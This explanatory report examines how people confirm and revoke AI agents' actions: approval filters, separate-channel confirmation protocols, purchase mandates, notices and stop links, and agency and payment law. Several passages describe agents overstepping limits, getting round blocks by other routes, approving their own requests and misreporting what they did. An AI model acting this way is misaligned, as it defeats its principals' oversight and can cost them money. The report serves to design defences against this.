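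Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, so also asking a person about every action would have added very little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

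The case for asking a person to confirm an action is strongest when the right decision depends on what the principal wants. In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history.

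In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants would let a model decide when to ask them, but only for low-stakes tasks, and another wouldn't use such a mode at all. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A block also doesn't always stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other routes after a refusal, and practitioners in the study described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. If the filter blocks Maria's agent from buying a $180 machine, the agent might order the parts separately. A person asked to confirm the second attempt is more likely than the filter to recognise it as the same purchase, as long as the request mentions the first attempt.

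For most principals, a mixture seems best. Maria can confirm the few actions that could seriously hurt her, cap the rest and use a filter to look for anything unusual. The evidence for asking her about everything is weak, because people miss most errors when they see too many requests. Most of the evidence for relying on a filter alone comes from one company's coding product, and a filter may be worse at judging grocery purchases or messages to a neighbour.

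In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey of IT and security professionals, reported in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 53% said that agents in their organisations do low-risk tasks alone and a person reviews riskier actions. Another 24% said a person is involved in most tasks, and 13% said agents work entirely by themselves. When asked what should govern an agent's behaviour, 63% named the risk of the action and 53% named a person's authorisation.

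Token Security, which sells controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The published results don't show how firms distinguish low risk from high risk, or how many requests their reviewers see.

When an agent exceeds its task, firms that only log its actions may find out late. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by the security company Zenity, found that firms take hours or even days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents.

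## How does confirmation on a separate channel work?

A confirmation protects Maria only if the answer comes from her. Suppose her shopping agent is about to buy a $180 coffee machine and shows a box in its own window for her to approve the order. The agent may have written the text in the box, so the order may be described wrongly. If the agent also operates the browser that shows the box, it may be able to press the approve button itself. The shop then receives an approval and can't tell whether Maria or the agent gave it.

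An agent can bypass an approval step without any bad intent. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. Vuppala argues that an approval record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier requests, he recommends asking for something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. His advice is based on experience, and he reports no measurements.

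### What has to be separate

A channel can be separate in one respect and shared in another, so it helps to check four parts of it.

| Part | What separation requires | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The agent can't read or operate it | The agent answers the prompt |
| Text | The service writes it from the order it will carry out | Maria approves an $18 filter and gets a $180 machine |
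| Secret used to answer | The agent doesn't know it and can't use it | The agent approves in Maria's name |
| Path back | The answer goes straight to the service | The agent changes the answer or uses it for another order |

A code sent by text message often fails on the last part. The code arrives on Maria's phone, which the agent may not be able to access, but if she types it into the agent's chat, the agent can choose what to do with a valid code. An approval app can fail on the second part if it displays whatever description the agent submitted. In Vuppala's design, the program that grants access reads the approved details from the approval record and ignores the agent's description of them.

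Maria also has to register her phone through a channel the agent can't use. If she can register a new phone by following an emailed link, an agent that reads her mail may be able to register its own device and approve its own orders. A service could prevent this by asking for confirmation on the old phone, or by waiting a few days and warning her through several channels before it accepts the new device.

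### When the agent controls the phone or the mailbox

Some agents operate a user's phone by reading and tapping the screen. A confirmation prompt on that phone is no better than one in the agent's window. The same is true of a link or code sent to a mailbox that the agent reads.

A 2018 EU regulation on payment authentication lets a customer shop and confirm on the same phone, but requires her bank to use separated secure environments on it and check for signs that someone has altered the phone or its software. These checks may not detect an agent that Maria installed herself and allowed to operate the screen, because nobody has altered anything.

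A second device, such as an old phone or a small card reader with its own display, is the cleanest solution. Some German banks have long offered such readers for approving transfers. A security key without a display is less useful because it proves only that someone touched it, and Maria still has to read the order on a screen the agent controls.

If Maria has only one phone, the service can require a fingerprint, which the agent can't supply by tapping. The phone should also block the agent from reading or changing the screen until she answers the prompt. Alternatively, Tom could confirm large purchases on his phone, as long as neither agent can operate it. If none of this is possible, the service shouldn't treat an answer to the prompt as confirmation, and Maria should place the order herself.

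### One confirmation, message by message

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for asking a user to approve a request on a different device from the one where it began. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer who uses her smartphone to approve a payment started at a shop's terminal. It notes that the user may not control the device where the request starts, such as a petrol pump or a bank teller's computer. Maria, too, may not control the device her agent uses to shop.

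CIBA involves a client, the program that needs the approval, and a provider, which can log the user in and ask her to approve. In this example, the shop is the client and the provider is Maria's login provider, which runs an app on her phone.

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 19:30:00 | The agent submits the order. The shop holds it and sends the provider a request that identifies Maria, the permission the shop wants and a short message to display. |
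| 19:30:01 | The provider checks the shop's identity and the request. It replies with a reference number that expires in 120 seconds. |
| 19:30:02 | The provider sends a prompt to Maria's phone. |
| 19:30:05 | The shop asks whether she has answered. The provider replies that the request is pending, and the shop keeps asking every 5 seconds. |
| 19:30:41 | Maria unlocks the app with her fingerprint, reads the prompt and approves. |
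| 19:30:45 | The shop asks again and receives an access token. The reference number no longer works. |
| 19:30:46 | The shop checks that it can still carry out the order as approved, then commits it. |

If Maria refuses, the provider returns "access denied" and the shop drops the order. If she doesn't answer, the reference number expires shortly after 19:32 without approval, and the shop has to send a new request. The shop can register to have the provider notify it of the answer or send it the token directly, instead of asking repeatedly.

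Two minutes is reasonable at a petrol pump, where the customer is waiting, but short for an agent that works while Maria is at dinner. CIBA lets the client ask for a longer expiry. The longer she has to answer, the more likely the price or stock is to change, so the shop's final check matters more.

The agent never handles the answer in this flow because the shop is the client. If the agent's software were the client, it would write the message that Maria reads and receive the token once she approved. CIBA would still prevent it from approving its own request, but the message might not match the order, and the token might allow more than one purchase. The provider may also issue a refresh token along with the access token, so a single tap could give the agent lasting access. A shop or gateway should therefore be the client, and should ask for permission to perform one action once.

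CIBA does little by itself to tell Maria what she is approving. The message in the prompt on her phone is optional, and its purpose is to show her that the prompt belongs to the request on the other screen. Fernandez and colleagues therefore suggest a short message, such as the random code "W4SCT". If Maria sees only that code, she can't tell whether she is approving a coffee machine or a television.

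Other standards build on CIBA to fix this. A profile from ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, requires a message that states the purpose in readable words. The OpenID Foundation has a version of CIBA for financial services. The client can also sign its request so that the provider can detect whether anyone changed it on the way.

CIBA has an optional defence against prompts that Maria didn't cause. She can have a user code, a secret different from her password, and the provider won't send her a prompt without it. The client must ask her for the code each time and must not store it. This works well at a shop counter but badly for an agent, which either has to ask Maria for the code before it can ask for her approval, or has to know the code already, which defeats the code's purpose. The standard lets providers exempt clients that have already established who the user is,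 which may include a shop where the customer is logged in.

### Approval as a reason to ask again

In CIBA, Maria's approval leads directly to a token. The OpenID Foundation is working on a more cautious protocol, the Access Request and Approval Profile (AARP), in which approval does not itself grant access. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes it as a standard way to handle actions that the rules currently forbid but that someone could approve.

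The company agent that pays invoices is a good example. Its rules allow automatic payments of up to 5,000. Suppose it tries to pay a supplier 8,000:

1. The company's payment gateway asks a policy service whether the agent may make the payment.
2. The policy service replies "no", but adds that the agent can request approval. It sets a deadline for the request and includes data that ties the request to this particular refusal.
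3. The gateway sends the request to an approval service and gets a reference number.
4. A manager approves the payment, perhaps hours later.
5. The gateway asks the policy service again, this time with the approval attached.
6. The policy service checks the approval against the company's current rules. The gateway makes the payment only if the answer is now "yes".

Step 6 matters when something has changed since the approval. In one of McGuinness's examples, a manager approves a request at 20:42 and the approval lasts until 00:42. If the company blocked the supplier at 21:00, the gateway would get a "no" at 21:05 even though the approval hadn't expired. It would also get a "no" if the manager had withdrawn the approval. The policy service can also tell the gateway whether to request a new approval, try again later or give up.

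An Okta executive quoted by the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that agents work around policy limits in increasingly complex ways. AARP gives an agent something useful to do after a refusal instead. The agent can keep the reference number, do other work and return to the payment later, even after a restart.

AARP doesn't require a person to confirm on a separate channel, so a company that wants this has to add the rule itself. The draft deliberately doesn't specify how the approver finds out about a request or what she sees, so a company could follow it and still display the request in the agent's window. It also allows software to give the approval instead of a person. It does require the approval service to check who may approve what, including any rule against approving one's own requests.

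The third gap is that an approval can cover more than the request that prompted it. By default, an approval applies to requests with the same user, resource and action as the refused one. Other details of the request, known as context, must also match, but only if the policy service has marked them as relevant. If the gateway sends the amount as context and the policy service hasn't marked it, an approval for a payment of 8,000 could also apply to a payment of 80,000 to the same supplier.

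Companies may also choose broader approvals on purpose. McGuinness notes that one approval for a whole class of resources can greatly reduce the number of requests from a busy agent. Such an approval is sensible for reading documents but would defeat the purpose of confirming a payment.

The OpenID Foundation announced AARP as a working group draft on 15 June 2026 and still plans further review and tests between different companies' systems.

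### Tying an approval to one purchase

EU payment law ties a customer's approval to the exact payment being approved. Under a 2018 regulation that has applied since September 2019, a customer approving an online payment must see the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. This requirement is known in the regulation as dynamic linking, and the European Commission's 2023 proposal for new payment rules keeps it.

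A bank can implement it with a secret key *k* shared between its server and Maria's banking app. When she approves, the app calculates

*c* = MAC(*k*, amount, payee, *n*)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and *n* is a number the bank uses only once. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment it is about to make. If Maria approved $180 to the shop and the request now says $1,800, the results differ and the bank refuses.

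The code is tied to the amount and payee, not the goods or delivery address, so it remains valid if the agent orders a different $180 machine from the same shop or sends the right one to the wrong address. The rule also lets banks skip the check for some online payments of up to €30, and one of the permitted limits allows five such payments in a row. At one write every 5 seconds, an agent could make all five in 25 seconds.

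**Signed purchase mandates** cover more of the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has changed since South described its Intent and Cart Mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

When Maria is present, a purchase works like this:

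1. The shop prepares the final order, called the checkout, and signs it.
2. The agent passes the details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that displays them to Maria and gets her agreement.
3. Once she agrees, the Trusted Surface returns signed mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout, a short value that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
4. The shop calculates the hash of its own checkout and refuses the order if the two differ.

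AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so it requires the Trusted Surface to run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with a related shopping protocol, adds that the platform must verify the shop's signature before showing the checkout to the user. Otherwise, Maria could approve a checkout that the shop never wrote.

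These rules separate the text from the agent well, but not necessarily the rest of the channel. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the agent's developer could also run the Trusted Surface. The signature may not be Maria's either. UCP describes two arrangements, one in which the signing key belongs to the platform and one in which it belongs to the user's payment credential. With a platform key, the shop relies on the platform's claim that Maria agreed. If the agent can operate the device that shows the Trusted Surface, it could confirm in Maria's place, even though the Trusted Surface has no language model.

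Maria can also approve a purchase in advance. She signs "open" mandates, which state limits rather than a particular order, and the agent later signs a final mandate within those limits. The open mandates name the agent's key, so nobody else can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not use them for a second checkout unless the first has been rejected. A single shop can't easily enforce this, because it doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. The company that issues the payment credentials can do so more easily.

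**American Express** has a similar system for its own cards. Its paper *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026) explains that the company stores the customer's intent as a structured contract covering what the agent may buy, where and for how much. Before issuing a payment credential for a purchase, the company checks that the intent is still valid and that the agent has kept to the customer's conditions. According to Inc. Russia, the customer first proves her identity and approves the recorded conditions. The system then creates an Intent ID and a Proof of Intent Token, which the agent exchanges for payment details that replace the real card number.

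Inc. Russia gives American Express' example of a customer who asks an agent for white Nike trainers in size 9. If the agent picks Adidas, American Express could stop the payment, but only if it knows what is in the basket. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* reports that the specification for sharing basket details was still under development, while those for recording intent and issuing payment credentials had been available since April 2026. A planned protection against agents' mistakes may not cover requests that nobody can verify, such as "best" or "really nice".

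| Record | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| European payment code | Amount and payee | Goods and delivery address |
| AP2 mandate, user present | The shop's signed checkout | Anything the checkout leaves out |
| AP2 mandate, user absent | The limits the user approved | Any order within those limits |
| American Express intent | Conditions such as seller, price limit and product features | Anything the conditions leave open |

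None of these is a settled standard for agents yet. Google has contributed AP2, and Mastercard its Verifiable Intent framework, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops passkeys. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as starting points for specifications that its members will develop further.

### A bad prompt and a good one

A perfectly bound approval is worth little if Maria doesn't understand what she approved. Here is a bad prompt for the coffee machine:

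> **Action required**
>
> Your assistant needs permission to finish a task for you. Reference: W4SCT
>
> [Allow] [Not now]

It doesn't mention the purchase, the price or the shop. "Not now" suggests that the request will come back until she allows it. A better prompt, in the shop's own app, might be:

> **Buy this coffee machine for $180?**
>
> Your shopping agent wants to place this order. We haven't charged you yet.
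>
> - **Item:** one espresso machine, black, new
> - **Total:** $180, including delivery
> - **Deliver to:** your home address
> - **Returns:** within 30 days, and you pay the postage
> - **Your limit:** your agents have spent $62 in the past 24 hours. This order would bring that to $242, and your limit is $150.
>
> If you don't answer by 20:00, we'll cancel the order.
>
> [Buy for $180] [Don't buy] [Stop this agent]

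The shop fills in every line from the order it will carry out. The buttons describe their effects, and doing nothing is safe. If the agent chooses a new address, the prompt should label it as new, because Maria might not read an address she expects to be right. The prompt deliberately leaves out the agent's reasons for the purchase. They could help her decide, but they could also persuade her to approve a bad order. A service that includes them should put them last and label them as the agent's words.

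The prompt is too long for a phone's lock screen, so the notification can show just "Buy a coffee machine for $180?" and open the app. The approval button then appears only on the full prompt.

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved far fewer unsafe actions when the request gave the details and summarised the consequence. Wording requests this way is therefore worth the effort, but other controls are still needed to catch the many mistakes that remain.

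### Do people notice altered details?

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this with bank transfers. Participants made payments at a simulated bank, which texted them the payment details and a code. In some messages, the account number differed from the one they meant to pay. About a fifth of these altered payments still went through when at least five digits were different, and about three-fifths did when only one digit was different.

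The study didn't use real money and is much older than today's banking apps, but comparing long numbers is still tedious, and software does it better. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer. A service can similarly compare each of an agent's orders with the recorded approval and ask Maria only about real differences.

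Maria may also never have seen the order before the prompt arrived, whereas the bank customers knew which account they wanted to pay. If she asked for "a coffee machine under $200", she can't notice that the agent has swapped one model for another. The service can help by showing her original request beside the order in the prompt, as long as it recorded that request when she made it and doesn't rely on the agent's memory of it.

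**Matching a number** helps prevent users from approving unexpected prompts. The screen where the request began displays a number, and the user has to type it into the app on her phone. A user who isn't looking at that screen doesn't know what to type. Microsoft reported that about 1% of users approve an unexpected prompt the first time they get one, and it has required number matching for sign-in prompts in its Authenticator app since 2023.

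This helps less when an agent starts the request in the background, because Maria may have no other screen to look at. If the agent tells her the number in its chat, she at least learns that the prompt came from her own agent. But the number doesn't depend on the amount, so it can't help her check whether the order is for $18 or $180.

**A passkey** replaces a password with a secret key stored on a device or in a password manager. To use it, Maria usually unlocks her device with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device then signs a one-time challenge from the service. An agent that has read all her mail and knows her passwords can't produce this signature unless it can open the password manager that holds the key. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake site can't collect it and use it elsewhere. Some payment services already use passkeys for agents' purchases. Visa's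 *Intelligent Commerce*, a guide for developers, describes a passkey service for authenticating the customer.

A passkey shows that someone able to unlock Maria's device approved something. It doesn't show that she read the order, and an ordinary passkey prompt doesn't display the price. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard under development, has the browser itself show the amount and payee and include them in the data the device signs. This is an improvement if the agent can't control the browser.

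Attackers also try to get people to approve requests they didn't start or don't understand, so every prompt should show who started the request and make refusing as easy as approving.

### Notices that arrive

Most of the agent's actions will trigger a notice or no message. The service that carried out the action should send the notice, because it has the record of what happened. The agent may report that an order failed when it went through, and a confused or hijacked agent may leave out the most important action. The agent can still write Maria a daily summary, but that shouldn't replace the services' notices.

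A notice needs to state what changed, when, which agent did it and how long she has to undo it. The courier's notice might be:

> **Your shopping agent moved Tom's parcel from Thursday to Friday.**
>
> We made this change at 14:20. You can move the parcel back until 18:00 today.
>
> [Move it back] [Stop this agent from using our service]

The courier should also send this message to Tom, since it is his parcel. If Maria received an accurate but vague message, such as "There was activity on your account", she would have to log in to find out whether it mattered to her, and after ten of these she would probably stop checking.

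**Delivery receipts** matter most when an action goes ahead unless Maria objects. "Sent" means only that the service passed the message on for delivery. A receipt from the phone network or the app shows that it reached her phone, and a tap inside the app suggests that someone opened it, although an agent that can operate the phone can also produce that tap.

A cancellation window should start when the message reaches the phone, not when the service sends it. If no receipt arrives, the service should try another channel and keep the action on hold. If Maria gets 50 such notices a month and 2% never arrive, she misses one a month on average. If the service sends a text message after each failure, and those texts independently fail 5% of the time, she misses about one every 20 months.

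Maria can't notice a message that never came, so her app should look for gaps. If the shop numbers its notices and the app has received 14 and 16, the app can fetch 15 and warn her that it was late. The shop also needs to notify her when her notification settings change, using the old address or phone as well as the new one. Otherwise, an agent with access to her account could turn off the warnings before doing anything else.

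**A stop link** lets Maria act on a notice immediately. It should lead to the service's own stop control and shouldn't require a password, because suspending an agent needs less proof than restarting it. It also has to keep working for as long as the agent has authority, since Maria may not read the notice until the next morning.

Opening the link shouldn't be enough to suspend the agent, because some mail systems automatically open links to check them for malware. Mailing lists had the same problem with unsubscribe links, and a 2017 internet standard solved it by distinguishing a deliberate request from a program opening the address. The stop page can make the same distinction by suspending the agent only when the user presses one large button.

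Like Maria's paper stop code, the link should only be able to suspend the agent, so it does little harm if she forwards the email to a friend or the agent finds it. After she presses the button, the page should show when the block took effect and remind her that it applies only at that service.

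## What does the law say about acts done after revocation?

If a shop accepts an order for a coffee machine from Maria's agent after she has revoked its authority, she may or may not have to pay. Agency law, the law on acting for other people, determines whether she owes the shop the price, which depends mainly on what the shop knew. Whether her bank can make her pay for the charge is a matter of payment law and depends mainly on what she told the bank, so the two answers can differ.

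### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

Agency law developed around people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. In common-law countries, including England and the US, such a person can bind the principal (the person he acts for) by doing what the principal has allowed, which is called actual authority. He can also bind the principal by doing something the principal hasn't allowed, if the principal's words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe it was allowed. This is called apparent authority.

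Revocation ends an agent's actual authority and apparent authority at different times. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, a revocation ends actual authority when the agent has notice of it. Under § 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the person dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

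The classic English case is *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A husband had let a tradesman understand that his wife could buy on his account. He then lost his mental capacity, which ended her authority, but the tradesman didn't know and kept supplying her. After the husband recovered, the Court of Appeal made him pay. The wife's authority ended through incapacity rather than revocation, but the same reasoning applies to both. A principal who leads people to believe that an agent has authority bears the risk until they learn that it has ended.

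An older American statement of the rule, in Chest of Books' *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority*, protects people who were already dealing with the agent in good faith, but only for acts within the agent's original authority. A shop that has sold groceries to Maria's agent for months has a better claim than one the agent first uses after the revocation. A shop that sells the agent a car has a weaker claim if Maria had authorized the agent to buy only groceries.

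A seller doesn't usually have to investigate, either. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), an article on English banking law, reports a recent Court of Appeal decision on this point. A third party has to inquire only if it has reason to believe the agent lacks authority. A message from Maria gives the shop such a reason, so she should tell the shop as well as the agent.

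A principal who has promised not to revoke an agent's authority can normally still revoke it, but may owe damages for breaking the promise. In a 2016 case described in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, an Australian wine producer withdrew its British agent's authority to collect money from customers, and the UK Supreme Court held that the authority had ended. If an AI developer's terms required 30 days' notice, Maria could probably still revoke the agent's authority at once.

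### Is software an agent in law?

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal. A program isn't a legal person and can't agree to anything. The Restatement's official commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts could deal with an order that an AI agent places after revocation in at least three ways.

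**The agent is a tool.** On this view, the order is Maria's own, as if she had left an automatic reorder running. Her instruction to stop has no legal effect if the program sends the order anyway, although a shop that knew of the instruction could hardly claim to believe that she meant to order the machine. Some recent decisions are consistent with this view. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The US appeals court in the Amazon case likewise treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The tool view stops firms from blaming their software, but it is harsh on a customer who did everything she could to stop her agent.

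**The developer is the agent.** A company that runs an AI agent is a legal person, so it could be Maria's agent in the ordinary sense. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. On this view, notice to the company would end its actual authority even if the notice never reached the model. The company might then owe Maria compensation for later orders. It might also owe the shop compensation, because a person who claims an authority he no longer has can be liable to those who relied on it. But there may be no such company, because some people run their agents themselves, as Summer Yue did on her own Mac mini.

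**Agency rules apply by analogy.** A court could ask whether the shop reasonably believed that Maria still stood behind the order. That test works well if the shop knows it is dealing with a program. But if the agent uses Maria's browser session, the shop thinks it is dealing with Maria and has no belief about an agent's authority. The closest rule in the Restatement is probably § 2.05, under which a person can be liable if she carelessly caused others to believe that a transaction was on her account, or if she knew they believed it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct them. Maria would be in a weak position if she watched her agent place orders and didn't tell anyone.

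The tradesman in *Drew v Nunn* had no easy way to find out that the wife's authority had ended, whereas a shop that receives an access token may be able to check with the issuer within milliseconds. A court might therefore decide that a shop can't reasonably rely on a token it didn't check. The English rule supports the shop, however, since it requires inquiries only where there is already a reason for doubt. Which view courts take will matter a great deal to shops that cache token checks instead of asking the issuer each time.

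Others think that applying old rules won't be enough. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. This would help a shop find out whom to ask, but only if shops used the register and governments supported it. Zhang and Xu propose a narrower right that would stop platforms from refusing a certified agent merely because it is automated. An agent that ignored a revocation would lose that protection.

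### Payments in the EU

Payment law is more precise about notice. The EU's current rules are in its second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which member states apply through national laws. Under Article 70, a card issuer must let customers report loss, theft or unauthorised use at any time, free of charge. After a report, the issuer must prevent all further use of the card. For 18 months, it must also give the customer the means to prove that she made the report, if she asks.

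Article 74 divides the losses from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card:

- Before she reports it, the customer may have to bear up to €50. She bears everything if she acted fraudulently, or if she broke her duties by gross negligence or on purpose.
- After she reports it, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently.
- If the issuer didn't keep a means of notification open, she also bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

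Legislators wrote these rules to deal with thieves, but Maria gave her agent the card number herself. She can argue that any use after revocation is unauthorised, so the issuer must block the card once she reports it. It is less clear whether the agent has "misappropriated" the card. The issuer might argue that sharing the number was grossly negligent, but that would affect only losses before her report.

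A customer can also withdraw her consent to a payment, but only until the payment becomes irrevocable. A card payment made through a shop generally becomes irrevocable when she gives the shop her consent. If the agent validly placed an order at 9:59, Maria can't use this rule to take back the payment at 10:00. If she disputes that she consented at all, Article 72 requires the issuer to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to show that she authorised the payment.

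A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules, but it doesn't apply yet. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that the text still needed the European Parliament's approval on 19 November. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. If the EU published it in January 2027, most of it would apply from about October 2028.

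The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the main duties on notification and blocking. The new law also adds controls that could help Maria. Payment firms will have to let customers set their own transaction limits (Mondaq, *PSD3 And PSR*). Banks will have to offer dashboards where customers can see and withdraw third parties' access to their accounts (Ifrim, 2026, *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*). These dashboards cover firms that connect through the bank's official interface, so an agent that has Maria's card number or password wouldn't appear there.

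### Payments in the United States

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, and one of its rules closely fits the case of an AI agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* sets out what counts as an unauthorised transfer. If a consumer gives someone her card or access code, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she has told the bank that they are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, if someone such as a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable for the transfers unless she has notified the bank.

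Maria is therefore protected if she tells the bank, but not if she tells only the agent. According to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she gives notice when she takes the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if no employee has received the message. But the commentary doesn't require banks to keep telephone lines open around the clock, whereas EU law requires a means of notification at all times.

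The definition also requires that the consumer receive no benefit from the transfer. If Maria keeps the coffee machine, she can't expect the bank to refund the price.

It isn't clear how the rule applies to software. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. If Maria gave her card number to a company that runs the agent, the company may be the person whose transfers she can stop by notifying the bank. If she runs the agent herself, a bank could argue that there is no other person and that every transfer is her own, even after notice. That would leave her worse off than if she had lent the card to her brother. A court might avoid that result by treating the agent like a person for this purpose, but the regulation has no provision for this.

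A separate rule covers preauthorised transfers, which recur at regular intervals and need no further action from the consumer. The payment for the agent's weekly grocery order is probably one if the grocer debits Maria's account automatically, but not if the agent places a new order each week. The CFPB's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* lets her stop such a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. For a payment due on Friday, she would normally have to tell the bank by Tuesday.

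She can also tell the bank that the grocer no longer has her authorisation. The bank must then block all future payments under that authorisation, without waiting for the grocer to stop charging. The bank may ask her to confirm in writing within 14 days, so a phone call alone might not be enough.

Credit cards come under a different US rule, Regulation Z, which counts a use as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority can therefore decide the card dispute as well as the dispute with the shop. As with debit cards, a cardholder who lends her card to someone is generally liable until she tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

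### An order at 10:02

Suppose Maria revokes her agent's authority at 10:00. The shop accepts the agent's order for a $180 coffee machine at 10:02 and charges her card at 10:05. She refuses the delivery, and the shop won't refund her.

The table gives the likely results, treating the agent like a person to whom she gave the card.

| Rule | If she told only the agent | If she also told the firm in question at 10:00 | Record that would decide it |
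|---|---|---|---|
| Common law, between Maria and the shop | Maria bears the loss if the shop reasonably believed she still stood behind the order | The shop bears it | When the shop received her message |
| EU card rules | Probably Maria, if the issuer can prove she authorised the payment | The issuer, unless she acted fraudulently | Proof of her report to the issuer, and the issuer's payment log |
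| US debit card | Maria | The bank | When she notified the bank, and what she told it |
| US credit card | Maria, in most cases | The issuer | When she notified the issuer, and what she told it |

The "firm in question" is the shop in the first row and the bank or card issuer in the others. Maria needs to tell both. If she tells only the bank, she may get her $180 back but still owe it to the shop under the contract. If she tells only the shop, she has a good claim against it, but the bank may treat the payment as authorised. An issuer that refunds her may recover the money from the shop under the card networks' rules.

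The result can change if she contacts the bank at 10:03, after the order but before the charge. Shops often ask the bank to approve a payment when they accept an order and collect the money later. If the bank approved this payment at 10:02, her notice probably came too late under both EU and US rules. If the bank first received the payment request at 10:05, it had two minutes to block the card. A bank statement that lists only the 10:05 charge doesn't show when the bank approved the payment.

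The shop's order log should therefore record when the shop accepted the order, which credential the agent used and whether the shop checked it. Maria should keep the receipts for her notices. If the agent logged in with her password, the logs may not show whether she or the agent placed the order, and the shop could suggest that she changed her mind.

Whether or not she wins this argument, an EU customer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she may have to pay the return postage. This covers a coffee machine, for example, but not fresh food or concert tickets.

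### What card issuers allow

Card issuers disagree on whether agents should use their cards. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal story from November 2026. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers allow it. Executives at other large banks told the Journal that spotting and blocking agents is difficult or impossible.

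Some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is like giving the card to a relative or friend. This comparison matches the commentary to Regulation E, so customers should be able to end the agent's permission by notifying the bank.

New contract terms at two banks go further. Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Chase's terms will let the bank rely on an agent's instructions as the customer's own from January 2027. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes both.

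Until the customer notifies the bank that she has revoked the agent's authority, such terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already provides. After that, they could matter a lot if they still treated the agent's transfers as the customer's. A bank would probably have trouble enforcing such a rule against a consumer, because she can't waive her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. The National Law Review advises banks to offer a "real revocation path", in which staff record the agent's name and provider, and the bank can change the customer's credentials and reset her registered devices.

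American Express has taken the opposite approach to losses. In April 2026, it promised to protect customers from erroneous purchases by agents registered with the company, according to Kubinec (2026) in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*. Kubinec doesn't mention revocation, though an order placed after revocation seems an obvious error. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider with such protection.

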